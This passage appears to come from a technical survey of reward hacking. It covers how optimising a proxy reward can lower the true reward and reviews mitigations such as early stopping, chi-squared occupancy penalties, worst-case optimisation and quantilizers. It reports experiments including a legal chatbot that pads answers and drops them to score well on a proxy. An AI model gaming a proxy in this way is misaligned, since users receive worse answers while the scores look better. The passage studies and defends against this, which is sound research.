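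A designer who knows that the angle between the proxy and true rewards is at most θ can use this bound to decide when to stop optimising. As long as the path is within 90° − θ of the proxy's direction, it is within 90° of the true reward's direction, so the true reward cannot fall. Once the path turns further, some reward within θ of the proxy would fall, and that could be the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues use this geometry for an early-stopping method, prove that it avoids the drop in true reward, and derive bounds on its regret.

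This protection can remove the whole benefit of the proxy. In the three-answer example, subtracting the plain average of each reward from its three values leaves (0.267, −0.033, −0.233) for the true reward and (0.04, −0.10, 0.06) for the proxy. The products of their matching entries sum to zero, so the angle between them is exactly 90°. Moving in the proxy's direction leaves the true reward at 0.743 until the policy stops giving answer B. After that, the policy moves towards C and the true reward falls. The rule stops at the point where B disappears, with no gain over the base policy, whereas the exponential path reached 0.862 with the same two rewards.

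The two paths differ because steepest ascent adds probability to C at a fixed rate, however rare C was, while the exponential formula multiplies the probability C already has. For a single question, the cosine of the angle is the correlation calculated as if all answers were equally likely, which is 0 here, compared with 0.88 under the base policy. The angle therefore doesn't depend on the base policy, even though gentle optimisation of this proxy works because of that policy. With the less padded version of C from the previous section, the angle is 4°. The path then turns by about 57° at the edge of the triangle, well within the limit of 86°, so it can continue under the rule to the best policy, "always A".

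The rule requires an upper bound, θ, on an angle that depends on the unknown true reward. A cautious designer will choose a large θ and stop early, giving up reward that a closer estimate would have allowed.

Karwowski and colleagues tested how often the true reward falls in small artificial environments, including grids, trees and random transition tables with up to 512 states. They drew two random rewards, took one as the true reward, and mixed in increasing amounts of the other to make ten proxies. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true reward rose and then fell as optimisation of the proxy increased. The drop was less severe for agents that gave little weight to later rewards.

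This rate depends on how the researchers generated the proxies. They mixed in random rewards, which a human designer would not do. The rate also includes any fall from the peak, even if the policy ends up far better than it started. The remaining 80.7% of cases do not prove that a new proxy is safe, because a designer cannot tell from a finite list of environments whether that proxy will lead to a fall.

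### Goldilocks' law

The identity also explains why even a very crude proxy can help a little. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider an agent that learns how its environment works but knows the true reward only through a fixed proxy. They measure the proxy's quality in bits of information about the true reward. The baseline, V₀, is the highest expected true reward that a policy can achieve if it is chosen with no information about the environment or the reward. Their example is a robot controlled by an untrained neural network, which will probably fall over and lie there, achieving nothing but doing no harm.

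Their result, which they call Goldilocks' law, is that however few bits the proxy may carry, some proxy within that limit and some positive optimisation strength λ give an expected true reward above V₀. The theorem assumes finitely many policies and outcomes. The base policy is an even mixture of the best uninformed policies, and a KL penalty keeps the agent close to it, so λ plays the role of t. The theorem also requires a positive probability that the policies in the mixture differ in how much true reward they actually earn.

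The covariance identity makes this plausible. At λ = 0 the expected true reward is V₀, and its slope is the covariance of proxy and true reward across the mixture, averaged over everything the designer is unsure about. A proxy that is blank 99.9% of the time and otherwise reveals the true reward carries very little information on average, but its expected covariance is positive because the policies in the mixture can differ. A small enough λ therefore produces a gain.

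For an agent that optimises without limit, Marklund and colleagues prove a result in the other direction. To keep its expected true reward above a safety threshold V†, the proxy must carry at least

(1/p)·KL(V† ‖ v)

bits. Here p is the highest chance that a fully informed agent could bring about any one outcome named in advance, averaged over environments. The number v is roughly what the agent would achieve by optimising an unrelated reward (its average true reward plus half a standard deviation), and the KL divergence compares two coins that land heads with probabilities V† and v. The formula has this form because the proxy must identify good outcomes and must cover enough of them for one to be attainable.

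With V† = 0.5, v = 0.01 and p = one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, less than 300 kilobytes. Marklund and colleagues reach prohibitive amounts of information by supposing that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that a sufficient plan would have to list millions or billions of outcomes. The formula gives such amounts only if good outcomes are astronomically rare among all possible ones. The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so that learning about one outcome reveals nothing about another. A second version lets similar outcomes share a reward and gives a bound of the same form.

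Goldilocks' law guarantees that a suitable proxy and a suitable λ exist, but it gives no way to find either, and the gain over V₀ may be tiny. The gain is also an average over the designer's uncertainty, so the true reward can fall in a particular case. The baseline is an untrained network, so the law does not guarantee that a developer who starts from a capable chatbot will improve on that chatbot.

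Marklund and colleagues also point out that their results concern a proxy fixed before the agent starts. They suggest letting people revise the proxy as they watch the agent act, but leave open the question of when this would prevent a catastrophe.

### What experiments have measured

Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the rise-and-fall curve well known among chatbot researchers in 2022. To avoid the cost of human judgement, they treated one fixed reward model, the "gold" model, as the true reward and trained proxy reward models on its choices. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) recount in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* that the gold reward first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence K from the base policy and then declined. More training data reduced the problem, but Gao and his co-authors found no simple law for how much it helped.

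Aouad and colleagues propose one. In their model, the true rewards of the possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each answer is relevant to a given question with probability p. The developer has M pairwise comparisons, chosen without knowledge of the rewards. Then no method of using them can improve the average true reward by more than

σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

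The two terms are separate limits, and the one from K would apply even to someone who knew the true reward. A standard inequality for KL divergence bounds the gain by K/s + s·σ²/2 for every positive s, and the smallest such bound, at s = √(2K)/σ, is σ·√(2K). The limit from M exists because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a typical question. Choosing the best of N normal draws gains at most about σ·√(2·log N). Aouad and colleagues construct a set of comparisons and a proxy that achieve the bound up to a constant factor.

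The practical advice is to let K grow in step with log(pM), since the data cannot support more optimisation than that. More data raises the limit on the gain only slowly. If every answer is relevant to every question (p = 1), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only 37%.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its choices. They generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions and had the proxy pick the best of N answers, for many values of N. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) fitted the peak gold reward best, with an R² of 0.992 (1 is a perfect fit), compared with 0.990 for log M, 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M. Results were similar when they replaced best-of-N with the exponential formula for π_t, and when they added enough noise to change a third of the labels.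 With noisy labels and the smallest proxy, however, log M fitted slightly better than √(log M). The experiment therefore clearly supports slow growth, but is weaker evidence for the exact form.

The researchers chose the best N for each proxy by looking at the gold reward, so a developer who cannot see the true reward may not reach the same peaks. The theory also explains why the gain levels off, but not why it falls. The proxy in their construction equals the expected true reward given the comparisons, so it does not overrate answers on average, and optimising it harder cannot reduce the expected true reward. A decline must come from a proxy that systematically overrates some answers, as the proxy in the three-answer example overrates C. The experiments also used a model in place of human judges and selected among finished answers without training a policy. Aouad and colleagues name human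 judges and policy training as subjects for future work.

The true reward can fall without rising first. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), Sahoo and Shenk trained a chatbot with 8 billion parameters on yes-or-no legal questions. The proxy scored answers by how many citations, legal jargon terms and words they contained, regardless of whether they were right. The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), sampled eight answers to each question, subtracted the group's average score from each answer's score and divided the result by the group's standard deviation. Because of this rescaling, a small spread in the proxy's scores would not by itself have slowed the training.

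Over about 15,000 scored answers, the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7, while the true reward (+1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none) stayed near zero. Sahoo and Shenk also tracked the correlation between the two rewards over a moving window of recent answers, which is close to the quantity used in the covariance identity. This correlation stayed around zero throughout and was often negative. Without a positive correlation, the identity does not guarantee an initial rise, and none appeared at the early checkpoints. Accuracy on 84 held-out questions was 50% after 15 of the 476 training steps, 44% after 30 and 33% after 45.

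The true-reward curve is flat even though accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50.0% to 7.2%. Accuracy fell because the share of responses with a properly formatted answer dropped from 90.0% to 10.9%. Wrong answers also became rarer, falling from 40% of questions to about 4%. The average true reward, which is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, therefore only fell from 0.10 to 0.03. A chatbot that guesses at random and one that never answers both score zero on this scale, so training could turn the first into the second without moving the curve. If the true reward had counted missing answers as failures, the curve would have dropped sharply.

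Sahoo and Shenk prove that leaving out the answer is optimal for such a proxy if doing so doesn't reduce citations, jargon or length. But the answers missing from their experiment may simply have been cut off. Responses could be at most 256 tokens long, and the chatbot had to put its answer at the end. The proxy kept rewarding extra words beyond that limit, so responses grew until they reached it. The study used one model and one training run, and only about 35 test responses still contained an answer after training. Of those, 65.7% were correct, compared with 55.6% before training, but that is too few responses to show that the chatbot's legal reasoning survived. Testing the trained chatbot again with a higher limit would show whether it had learnt to avoid answering or had only run out of space.

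## Can a penalty for leaving known behaviour give a guarantee?

The covariance identity covers only one small step at a time. To approve a change from the base policy to a quite different one, the designer needs a limit on how misleading the proxy can be along the way. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a limit that depends only on the proxy gain, the correlation r under the base policy and the χ² divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures.

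### A lower bound on the true gain

The result is simplest with gains measured in standard deviations under the base policy:

G = (J_R(π) − J_R(π_base)) / σ and G̃ = (J_R̃(π) − J_R̃(π_base)) / σ̃.

If r is positive and the new policy π never does anything that the base policy never does, then

G ≥ (1/r)·(G̃ − √((1 − r²)·χ²)).

The proof splits the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and a remainder. Subtract from each reward its average under the base policy, divide by its standard deviation, and call the results Z and Z̃. Then write

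Z̃ = r·Z + U.

Under the base policy, the remainder U has mean zero and variance 1 − r², and is uncorrelated with Z. Averaging both sides over the new policy gives G̃ = r·G + E_π[U]. The proxy gain can therefore exceed r times the true gain only if U is positive on average under the new policy.

How much it can do so depends on how far it has moved. Since U averages zero under the base policy,

E_π[U] = Σ (μ_π − μ_base)·U = Σ [√μ_base·U]·[(μ_π − μ_base)/√μ_base].

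By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a sum of products is at most the square root of one sum of squares times the square root of the other. The squares of the left-hand factors sum to 1 − r², the variance of U. The squares of the right-hand factors sum to Σ (μ_π − μ_base)²/μ_base, which is the χ² divergence. So E_π[U] is at most √((1 − r²)·χ²), and rearranging gives the bound.

In the three-answer example, r is 0.88 and the bound works out as follows:

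| Policy | Proxy gain G̃ | χ² | Lower bound on G | True gain G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | +0.97 | 1.04 | +0.55 | +1.00 |
| Always C | +1.25 | 49 | −2.39 | −2.19 |

The proxy gain is larger for C, but the bound is positive only for A. Laidlaw and colleagues use the bound in training by maximising J_R̃(π) − λ·√χ² with λ = σ̃·√(1 − r²), so a better-correlated proxy needs a smaller penalty. The bound is zero for the base policy, so a policy that maximises the bound never earns less true reward than the base policy, provided the designer has not overestimated r. An underestimate is safe, because a bound that is positive for one value of r is positive for every higher value.

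### Direction matters more than distance

The bound is positive exactly when

G̃/√χ² > √(1 − r²).

The left-hand side is the correlation, under the base policy, between the proxy reward and the probability ratio μ_π/μ_base. It must exceed 0.48 when r is 0.88, 0.87 when r is 0.5, and 0.995 when r is 0.1. A smaller change of the same kind doesn't help. Following the new policy half the time and the base policy otherwise halves both G̃ and √χ², so their ratio doesn't change.

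For a single question, the condition always holds if the designer multiplies the base probability of each answer by 1 + s·Z̃(y), with s small enough that no probability becomes negative. The proxy gain is then s, the χ² divergence is s², and the true gain is exactly r·s. The designer only needs to know that r is positive. In the example, B's probability reaches zero at s = 0.98. The policy then answers A 95.5% of the time and C 4.5%, for a true reward of 0.878, slightly above the peak of 0.862 on the exponential path. Success conditioning also reweights answers linearly, which is why Russo could calculate its effect exactly.

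When there are many questions or steps, such a change may be impossible. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for every r between 0 and 1 there is a task in which some policy improves on the base policy under both rewards, yet no policy has a positive bound. Their example for r = 0.5 has two questions. One comes up two thirds of the time, and the base policy answers it well or badly with equal probability. The true reward is 1 for the good answer, −1 for the bad one and 0 for any reply to the other question. The proxy reward is 1 for the good answer, 0 for the bad one and −1 for any reply to the other question. A policy that always gives the good answer has a true gain of 0.82 and a proxy gain of 0.41, but its bound is −0.60.

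The proxy ranks the two answers correctly here. Its correlation is low because it scores the other question badly, and no policy can change that. Since a chatbot does not choose its questions, its designer can subtract each question's average under the base policy from both rewards without changing any policy's gain. In this construction, doing so raises the correlation to 1 and makes the bound equal the true gain. This fix does not carry over to tasks with many steps, where the policy influences which situations come up.

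Laidlaw and colleagues also construct, for every r, a task in which maximising the bound leads to the best possible policy, so correlation alone does not determine whether the method can help. But a weak correlation limits how much gain the bound can guarantee. The proxy gain cannot exceed √χ², so the bound is at most (1 − √(1 − r²))/r times √χ². For small r that factor is about r/2, or 5% at r = 0.1.

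### Small changes that add up

Chatbot developers usually base their penalty on how much the new policy's action probabilities differ from the base policy's in each situation. In a long task, a policy can stay very close to the base policy by this measure and still reach quite different states. Laidlaw and colleagues describe a simulated diabetes patient whose controller gives slightly less insulin at each step, because the proxy counts the cost of insulin. The doses look normal, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

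They also prove that no penalty on action probabilities alone can give a general guarantee. The result covers every f-divergence, including KL and χ², and any fixed way of scaling it. In their construction, the true and proxy rewards agree in part of the environment, which keeps the correlation at r. The rest consists of a good state and a bad state from which there is no return. The true reward is 1 in the good state and −1 in the bad one, and the proxy reverses these values.

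In an example with r = 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.99, the base policy leaves the good state with a probability of 1% per step and the new policy with 2%. This small change cuts the good state's share of the discounted time spent in the two states from a half to a third. The true reward falls by 0.083 and the proxy rises by the same amount. The KL divergence between the two policies' action probabilities averages only about 0.0003 over time, so the penalty coefficient β would have to exceed 250 to make the change unattractive. With a discount factor closer to 1, even 250 would not be enough. By contrast, the penalty on state occupancy, √((1 − r²)·χ²), is 0.14, which outweighs the proxy gain.

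The two kinds of penalty are the same for a chatbot that gives a single answer. The KL versions are the same even if each word piece counts as a separate action, because only one sequence of word pieces leads to any given text. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two kinds to differ when developers train chatbots over several turns of conversation or with tools.

### The penalty in five environments

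To test the theory, Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies in five environments where optimising the proxy leads to reward hacking. Two were the traffic and glucose simulators. The third was a pandemic simulator in which the policy sets the level of lockdown and the proxy omits the political cost. The fourth was a small grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, because all the tomatoes appear watered from there. The fifth was the chatbot, with a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy.

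Nobody can calculate occupancy measures directly in the larger environments, so the researchers trained a second neural network to tell the new policy's behaviour from the base policy's. Its output gives an estimate of the probability ratio. They alternated between updating this network and updating the policy. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on actions | χ² on state-action occupancy | Trained on true reward |
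|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | 16.94 | not run |
| Tomato grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, the true reward fell below the base policy's in every environment. The penalty on state-action occupancy raised it above the base policy's in all of them. This penalty achieved 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward in glucose control, but only 11% in the pandemic simulator. The two action penalties failed in glucose control, as the theory predicts, and made almost no difference in the pandemic simulator.

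The evidence that χ² works better than KL is weaker than the evidence that penalising occupancy works better than penalising actions. A KL penalty on state-action occupancy also did well in glucose control, at −48.9. In the pandemic simulator, the best result (−10.24) came from a KL penalty on how often the policy visits each state. For the chatbot, χ² beat KL by 0.13, but the standard deviation between training runs was 0.27 for KL and 0.07 for χ².

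These results also do not test the guarantee. For each penalty, the table shows the coefficient that gave the highest true reward. A designer who cannot see the true reward could not have picked it. The χ² coefficients ranged from σ̃ down to a hundredth of σ̃, or a ten-thousandth for the chatbot. The theorem covers only coefficients of at least σ̃·√(1 − r²), so it would cover the smallest ones only if the correlation were almost perfect. The experiments show that staying near the base policy can work well, whether or not the bound was positive.

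### Optimising against the worst possible reward

The bound of Laidlaw and colleagues holds for every true reward with correlation r, but a tighter bound is possible. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead consider all rewards that have a given average and standard deviation under the base policy and a correlation r with the proxy. For each policy, they find the reward in this set that gives it the lowest value, then choose the policy for which this lowest value is highest.

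The worst case has an exact formula, which Liu and colleagues derive with Lagrange multipliers. The decomposition used earlier gives the same answer if one splits the true reward instead of the proxy:

Z = r·Z̃ + W.

Here W is uncorrelated with the proxy and has a variance of 1 − r². The true gain is r·G̃ + E_π[W]. To bound E_π[W], split the change in the policy as well: μ_π/μ_base − 1 equals G̃·Z̃ plus a part uncorrelated with the proxy, whose mean square under the base policy is χ² − G̃². Only this last part can affect E_π[W], so by Cauchy–Schwarz

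G ≥ r·G̃ − √((1 − r²)·(χ² − G̃²)).

Equality holds when W is a negative multiple of the uncorrelated part, so some reward in the set reaches the bound. The bound agrees with the closed form of Liu and colleagues for rewards with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Other averages and standard deviations shift and stretch the result without changing which policy is best.

In the example, the bound for "always A" rises from +0.55 to +0.70, and the bound for "always C" rises from −2.39 to −2.19, which is its actual gain. With three answers, only two rewards have the required average, standard deviation and correlation. One is the true reward, and the other gives 0.852 to A, 0.606 to B and 1.43 to C, which would make C the best answer. The policy with the best worst case is the linear reweighting described above, with 95.5% A and 4.5% C. It does equally well under both rewards.

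The tighter formula guarantees larger gains, but it doesn't certify any additional policy as safe because both bounds are positive for the same policies. For a positive proxy gain, squaring both sides shows that r·G̃ exceeds √((1 − r²)·(χ² − G̃²)) exactly when G̃ exceeds √((1 − r²)·χ²).

A designer can do better by ruling out implausible rewards. In the example, the true reward is a probability and cannot exceed 1, so the designer can discard the alternative that gives C a value of 1.43. Liu and colleagues apply this idea to rewards that are weighted sums of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between cars, with non-negative weights. The worst-case weights then show which features a policy neglects. To get a closed form, they transform the features to be uncorrelated and require the weights on the transformed features to be non-negative. This is not generally the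 same as requiring the original weights to be non-negative, so the worst case they compute may differ from the intended one.

They retrained both their general method and the occupancy penalty of Laidlaw and colleagues in the same five environments, then compared the two. The next table gives the true reward in each environment's own units and the worst case in standard deviations. The worst case leaves out any behaviour the base policy never showed, since a reward with correlation r could be arbitrarily bad there.

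| Environment and assumed r | Base policy, true reward | Occupancy penalty, true reward | Worst-case method, true reward | Occupancy penalty, worst case | Worst-case method, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, 0.3 | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic, 0.7 | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose (thousands), 0.9 | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
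| Tomato grid world, 0.4 | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| Chatbot, 0.4 | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

The worst-case method did better on its own measure in all five environments. On the true reward, it did better in the pandemic simulator and glucose control but worse in the other three. In this comparison, the pandemic policy trained with the occupancy penalty earned less true reward than the base policy, which is reward hacking in the strict sense.

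All the worst-case values are negative, so neither method could guarantee an improvement at the assumed correlation. They also show that training fell short of the method's own objective, because the base policy has a worst case of exactly zero and a perfect optimiser would never do worse than that. By this measure, keeping the base policy would have been better in all ten cases, although the true reward rose in nine of them.

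Liu and colleagues assumed the correlation r rather than measuring it, which complicates the comparison. They tried several values of r and kept the one whose policy had the best worst case. A higher r allows fewer harmful rewards, and for the traffic policy it improves the worst case from −268 at r = 0.3 to −22 at r = 0.9, which is still far from a guarantee. Without better information, they suggest starting from a moderate value.

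The version with known features produced the only positive worst cases, +0.20 in traffic and +0.65 in the pandemic simulator. These worst cases cover only rewards built from the features already in the proxy. When the researchers instead used the features of the true reward, which include commuting time in traffic and political cost in the pandemic, the values fell to −0.12 and −0.17. This guarantee can therefore also fail when the proxy omits a feature of the true reward.

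Both methods depend on the network that estimates the probability ratio. Liu and colleagues found that in the original set-up this network received too little training to detect rare behaviour. Training it longer roughly halved the time the traffic policy spent on behaviour the base policy never showed, from 0.038% to 0.018%. But the true reward in traffic also fell, from −666 to −799, so a more accurate estimate of the penalty does not always improve the result.

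### What a KL penalty misses

KL can give a bound of the same form, but only with an extra assumption about the proxy's errors. If the remainder U were normally distributed under the base policy, the inequality behind the limit σ·√(2K) in the previous section would show that E_π[U] is at most √(2·(1 − r²)·KL). For "always C", this would put the true gain at −0.10 or higher, but it is actually −2.19. The assumption fails because the base policy gives C 2% of the time, and C's remainder is 6.6 standard deviations above average. A normal variable would be that high less than once in ten billion draws.

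Rare answers with very large errors can make a KL penalty useless. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies this for heavy-tailed rewards, meaning those whose probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than every exponential e^(−tx) with t > 0. The paper proves that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy and has a finite average, then for any reward level and any positive KL limit, some policy has an average proxy reward above that level and a KL divergence from the base policy below that limit.

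Their proof constructs a policy that rarely departs from the base policy but takes extreme actions when it does. For a concrete case, let the proxy be the true reward plus an independent error, and let the probability that the error exceeds t be 1/t³ for every t above 1. The new policy copies the base policy except in a fraction 10/t of its answers, which it draws from the base policy's answers with errors above t. Those errors average 1.5·t, so the proxy reward rises by about 15 whatever the value of t:

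| Error threshold t | Share of extreme answers | Proxy gain | KL | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 15 | 1.06 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 15 | 0.020 | 1,000,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 | 100,000,000 |

The true reward does not change, because the policy selects answers only by their errors. As t grows, the policy keeps the whole proxy gain while its KL divergence approaches zero, because the share of extreme answers falls faster than the logarithm of their probability ratio grows. But its χ² divergence grows without limit.

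A χ² penalty therefore works under a much weaker condition, that the proxy's standard deviation σ̃ is finite. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the proxy gain is then at most σ̃·√χ², so a small χ² divergence allows only a small proxy gain. If σ̃ is infinite, the correlation r is undefined and the theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues does not apply either.

In the cases that Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart, the proxy reward grows without limit while the true reward ends up no better than the base policy's. This need not be reward hacking in the strict sense. The KL-regularised optimum is undefined in such cases because the constant Z(t) that should make the probabilities sum to one is infinite for every positive t.

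Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true reward and the error are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty towards zero raises the true reward without limit. For example, if both parts of the proxy are normally distributed, the exponential formula raises the average true reward by t·σ², so it keeps rising with t even though the average error rises too.

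The same contrast appears without a KL penalty when a developer accepts only answers whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold and keeps raising that threshold. If the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, an extreme proxy reward is almost always due to an extreme error, and the average true reward of accepted answers returns to its starting value. If the error's tail is light enough, that average rises indefinitely, provided again that the true reward has no upper limit.

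The favourable results assume that error and true reward are independent, which Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate. The padded answer C is an example, with a large error and a low true reward. Kwa and colleagues examined the tails of two openly available reward models and found them mostly consistent with light-tailed rewards. They also searched for texts that one of these models would score extremely highly. A chatbot that used the best such text 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from its starting point and gain less than 0.03 in average proxy reward, so the theorem's low-divergence exploit was not available for that model.

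A chatbot with a maximum answer length has finitely many possible answers, so its reward cannot be strictly heavy-tailed. The reward can still look heavy-tailed over the range that matters, and Kwa and colleagues warn that future sources of reward may do so. Bounding the proxy reward above and below prevents the unlimited version of the problem, but it would not help in the three-answer example, where the proxy rewards already lie between 0.48 and 0.64.

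### Other ways to limit probability ratios

Large ratios are also a problem for a reward model that has no systematic bias but was trained on few examples of some answers. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, consider a developer who has a fixed set of comparisons between answers from the base policy. They measure how well these data cover a policy π by a coverage coefficient, the policy's average probability ratio E_π[π/π_base], which equals 1 + χ². A high value means the policy often gives answers that are rare in the data. In the example, the coefficient is 2.04 for "always A" and 50 for "always C".

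Their method, χ²-preference optimisation, changes one line of direct preference optimisation, a popular way to train a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. The change corresponds to a penalty that combines KL and χ². If one adds half the χ² divergence to the KL penalty and differentiates as before, the optimum satisfies

π(y)/π_base(y) + log(π(y)/π_base(y)) = R(y)/β + constant.

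For large rewards, the probability ratio now grows roughly in proportion to the reward, rather than exponentially, as it does under KL alone. Huang and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons needed to match any given policy depends on how well the data cover that policy. For methods without such caution, the number typically depends on the worst-covered candidate policy. The guarantee assumes that the comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model with the true reward, so it does not cover raters who prefer padded responses.

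Quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limit the ratio directly. A quantilizer draws an answer at random from the top fraction q of the base policy's answers, as ranked by the proxy, so no answer becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base policy. The expected harm from harmful answers is therefore also at most 1/q times what it was, however wrong the proxy is about them. Laidlaw and colleagues list quantilizers among the alternatives to their own method.

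With q = 0.51 in the three-answer example, the quantilizer chooses among all the C and A answers. It answers C 4% of the time and gets a true reward of 0.880. With q = 0.1, it answers C 20% of the time and the true reward is 0.80. With q = 0.02, it always answers C. The limit on harm requires no correlation or estimate of r, but it does not guarantee improvement, and it is useful only if the base policy's expected harm is small compared with q.

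## When does proxy data reduce the expert labels needed?

The guarantees so far apply to a designer who optimises the proxy and never sees the true reward. Many designers also have some expert labels, and then a proxy can be useful even when its recommendations are wrong. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with an experienced doctor and student doctors.

Two university students in their twenties have had a headache every morning for a few days, which they describe in different words. A third patient, a 40-year-old teacher, has fever, nausea and back pain. The experienced doctor orders a blood test for the first two, because a headache after lying down can be a sign of something serious, and orders a heart recording for the teacher. The student doctor blames stress for the headaches and prescribes painkillers, and tells the teacher to rest, eat well and exercise.

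The student doctor treats all three patients wrongly but sorts them into the same two groups as the experienced doctor. If thousands of student prescriptions show which patients belong together, the experienced doctor only has to correct the treatment for each group, which may take just a few prescriptions.

### Why pooling the labels fails

Training on both kinds of label together gives a policy close to the students'. Suppose experienced doctors prefer the blood test to painkillers in 90% of comparisons and students prefer it in 10%. With 200 expert comparisons and 20,000 student comparisons, the blood test wins 10.8% of the pooled comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model then gives the blood test a reward 2.11 below that of painkillers, compared with 2.20 below using only the student comparisons and 2.20 above using only the expert ones.

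The designer could give the expert labels more weight. Counting each one a hundred times would only produce a tie between the two treatments. A larger weight would rank the blood test higher, but the result would then depend mostly on 200 noisy expert labels rather than on the students' data.

Student comparisons alone can at best reproduce the students' reward, no matter how many there are. Two hospitals could have identical students, but the experienced doctors at one could disagree with those at the other about morning headaches. Any method that learned only from the students would produce the same policy in both hospitals, so it would be wrong in at least one. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the designer needs at least some expert labels, and that the proxy policy and the true policy must have something in common.

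### Four conditions

The December 2024 version of their paper states what the two policies must share. Write π_true(·|x) for the true policy's answer distribution for question x, meaning the probabilities it gives to all possible answers. This is the KL-regularised optimum for R. Write π_proxy(·|x) for the corresponding distribution under R̃, and X for the set of all questions. The distance between two answer distributions p and q is

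d(p,q) = β·max_y |log(p(y)/q(y))|.

The condition of shared level sets requires both policies to group the questions in the same way:

π_true(·|x₁) = π_true(·|x₂) if and only if π_proxy(·|x₁) = π_proxy(·|x₂).

Zhu and colleagues expect student doctors to meet this condition, but not crowd workers with no medical background, because basic medical training covers which details of a patient's account matter. Their proof uses only one direction of the condition, that the true policy treats two questions alike whenever the proxy policy does. Students can therefore split one of the expert's groups in two without harm, because the policy can learn from the expert labels to treat both halves the same way.

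Their example comes close to breaking this condition. The experienced doctor treats morning headaches differently from other headaches. A student who blames stress for every headache groups together patients whom the doctor would treat differently.

Image inclusion concerns the treatments themselves. Every answer distribution that the true policy gives to some question must be one that the proxy policy also gives to some question, though perhaps to a different one:

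π_true(X) ⊆ π_proxy(X).

Zhu and colleagues explain this condition as the student doctor being able, in principle, to express any valid medical advice. The formula is stricter, because it requires that the students actually give that advice to some patient, and with the same probabilities. With a single question, the condition holds only when the proxy policy is already correct. In the three-answer example with β = 0.1, the true policy answers A 95% of the time and the proxy policy 77% of the time, so the condition fails even though r is 0.88. The theorem is therefore useful only when there are many questions and the proxy's answer to one of them is right for another.

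A further condition, finite-dimensional encoding, limits how varied the answer distributions can be. There must be a function φ, the decoder, that turns each point of a D-dimensional shape V into an answer distribution and covers everything the proxy policy produces:

π_proxy(X) ⊆ φ(V), with V ⊂ ℝᴰ.

V must be bounded and convex, with flat faces and D + 1 corners. Different points must give different distributions, and neither φ nor its inverse may stretch distances by more than a constant factor.

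Without this condition, the number of dimensions would be enormous. A vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces gives about 2.5 billion texts of one or two pieces, and an answer distribution over them has almost as many free probabilities. With no limit on length, the dimension is infinite. Zhu and colleagues argue that only a small fraction of texts are valid sentences, and even fewer are valid medical advice, so a much smaller D may be enough.

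The remaining condition is that the step from proxy policy to true policy is Lipschitz, which means that it never magnifies distances by more than a fixed factor L:

d(π_true(·|x₁), π_true(·|x₂)) ≤ L·d(π_proxy(·|x₁), π_proxy(·|x₂)).

The inequality requires that the expert doctor's treatment change little between two patients whenever the students' treatment does. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a student whose dosage is close to the expert's satisfies this, and that crowdsourced preferences and hostile raters do not. But the inequality compares how much each doctor's treatment changes between patients, not their doses for the same patient. Students who always prescribe far too much can therefore satisfy it if their doses vary with the expert's. Students who give everyone 10 mg, where the expert adjusts the dose between 9 and 11 mg, violate it even though they are always within 1 mg of the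 expert's dose.

If the proxy policy gives two questions the same answer distribution, the right-hand side is zero, so the true policy must also give the two questions the same distribution as each other. The inequality therefore implies the half of the shared level sets condition that is needed. In their 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) poster, Zhu and colleagues use the inequality in place of both conditions, which leaves three conditions in total.

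### The adapter

Under these conditions, Zhu and colleagues prove in their Theorem 3 that the true policy is the proxy policy with one small part added. The two policies have the form

π_proxy(·|x) = φ(Θ·τ(x)) and π_true(·|x) = φ(Θ·a(τ(x))).

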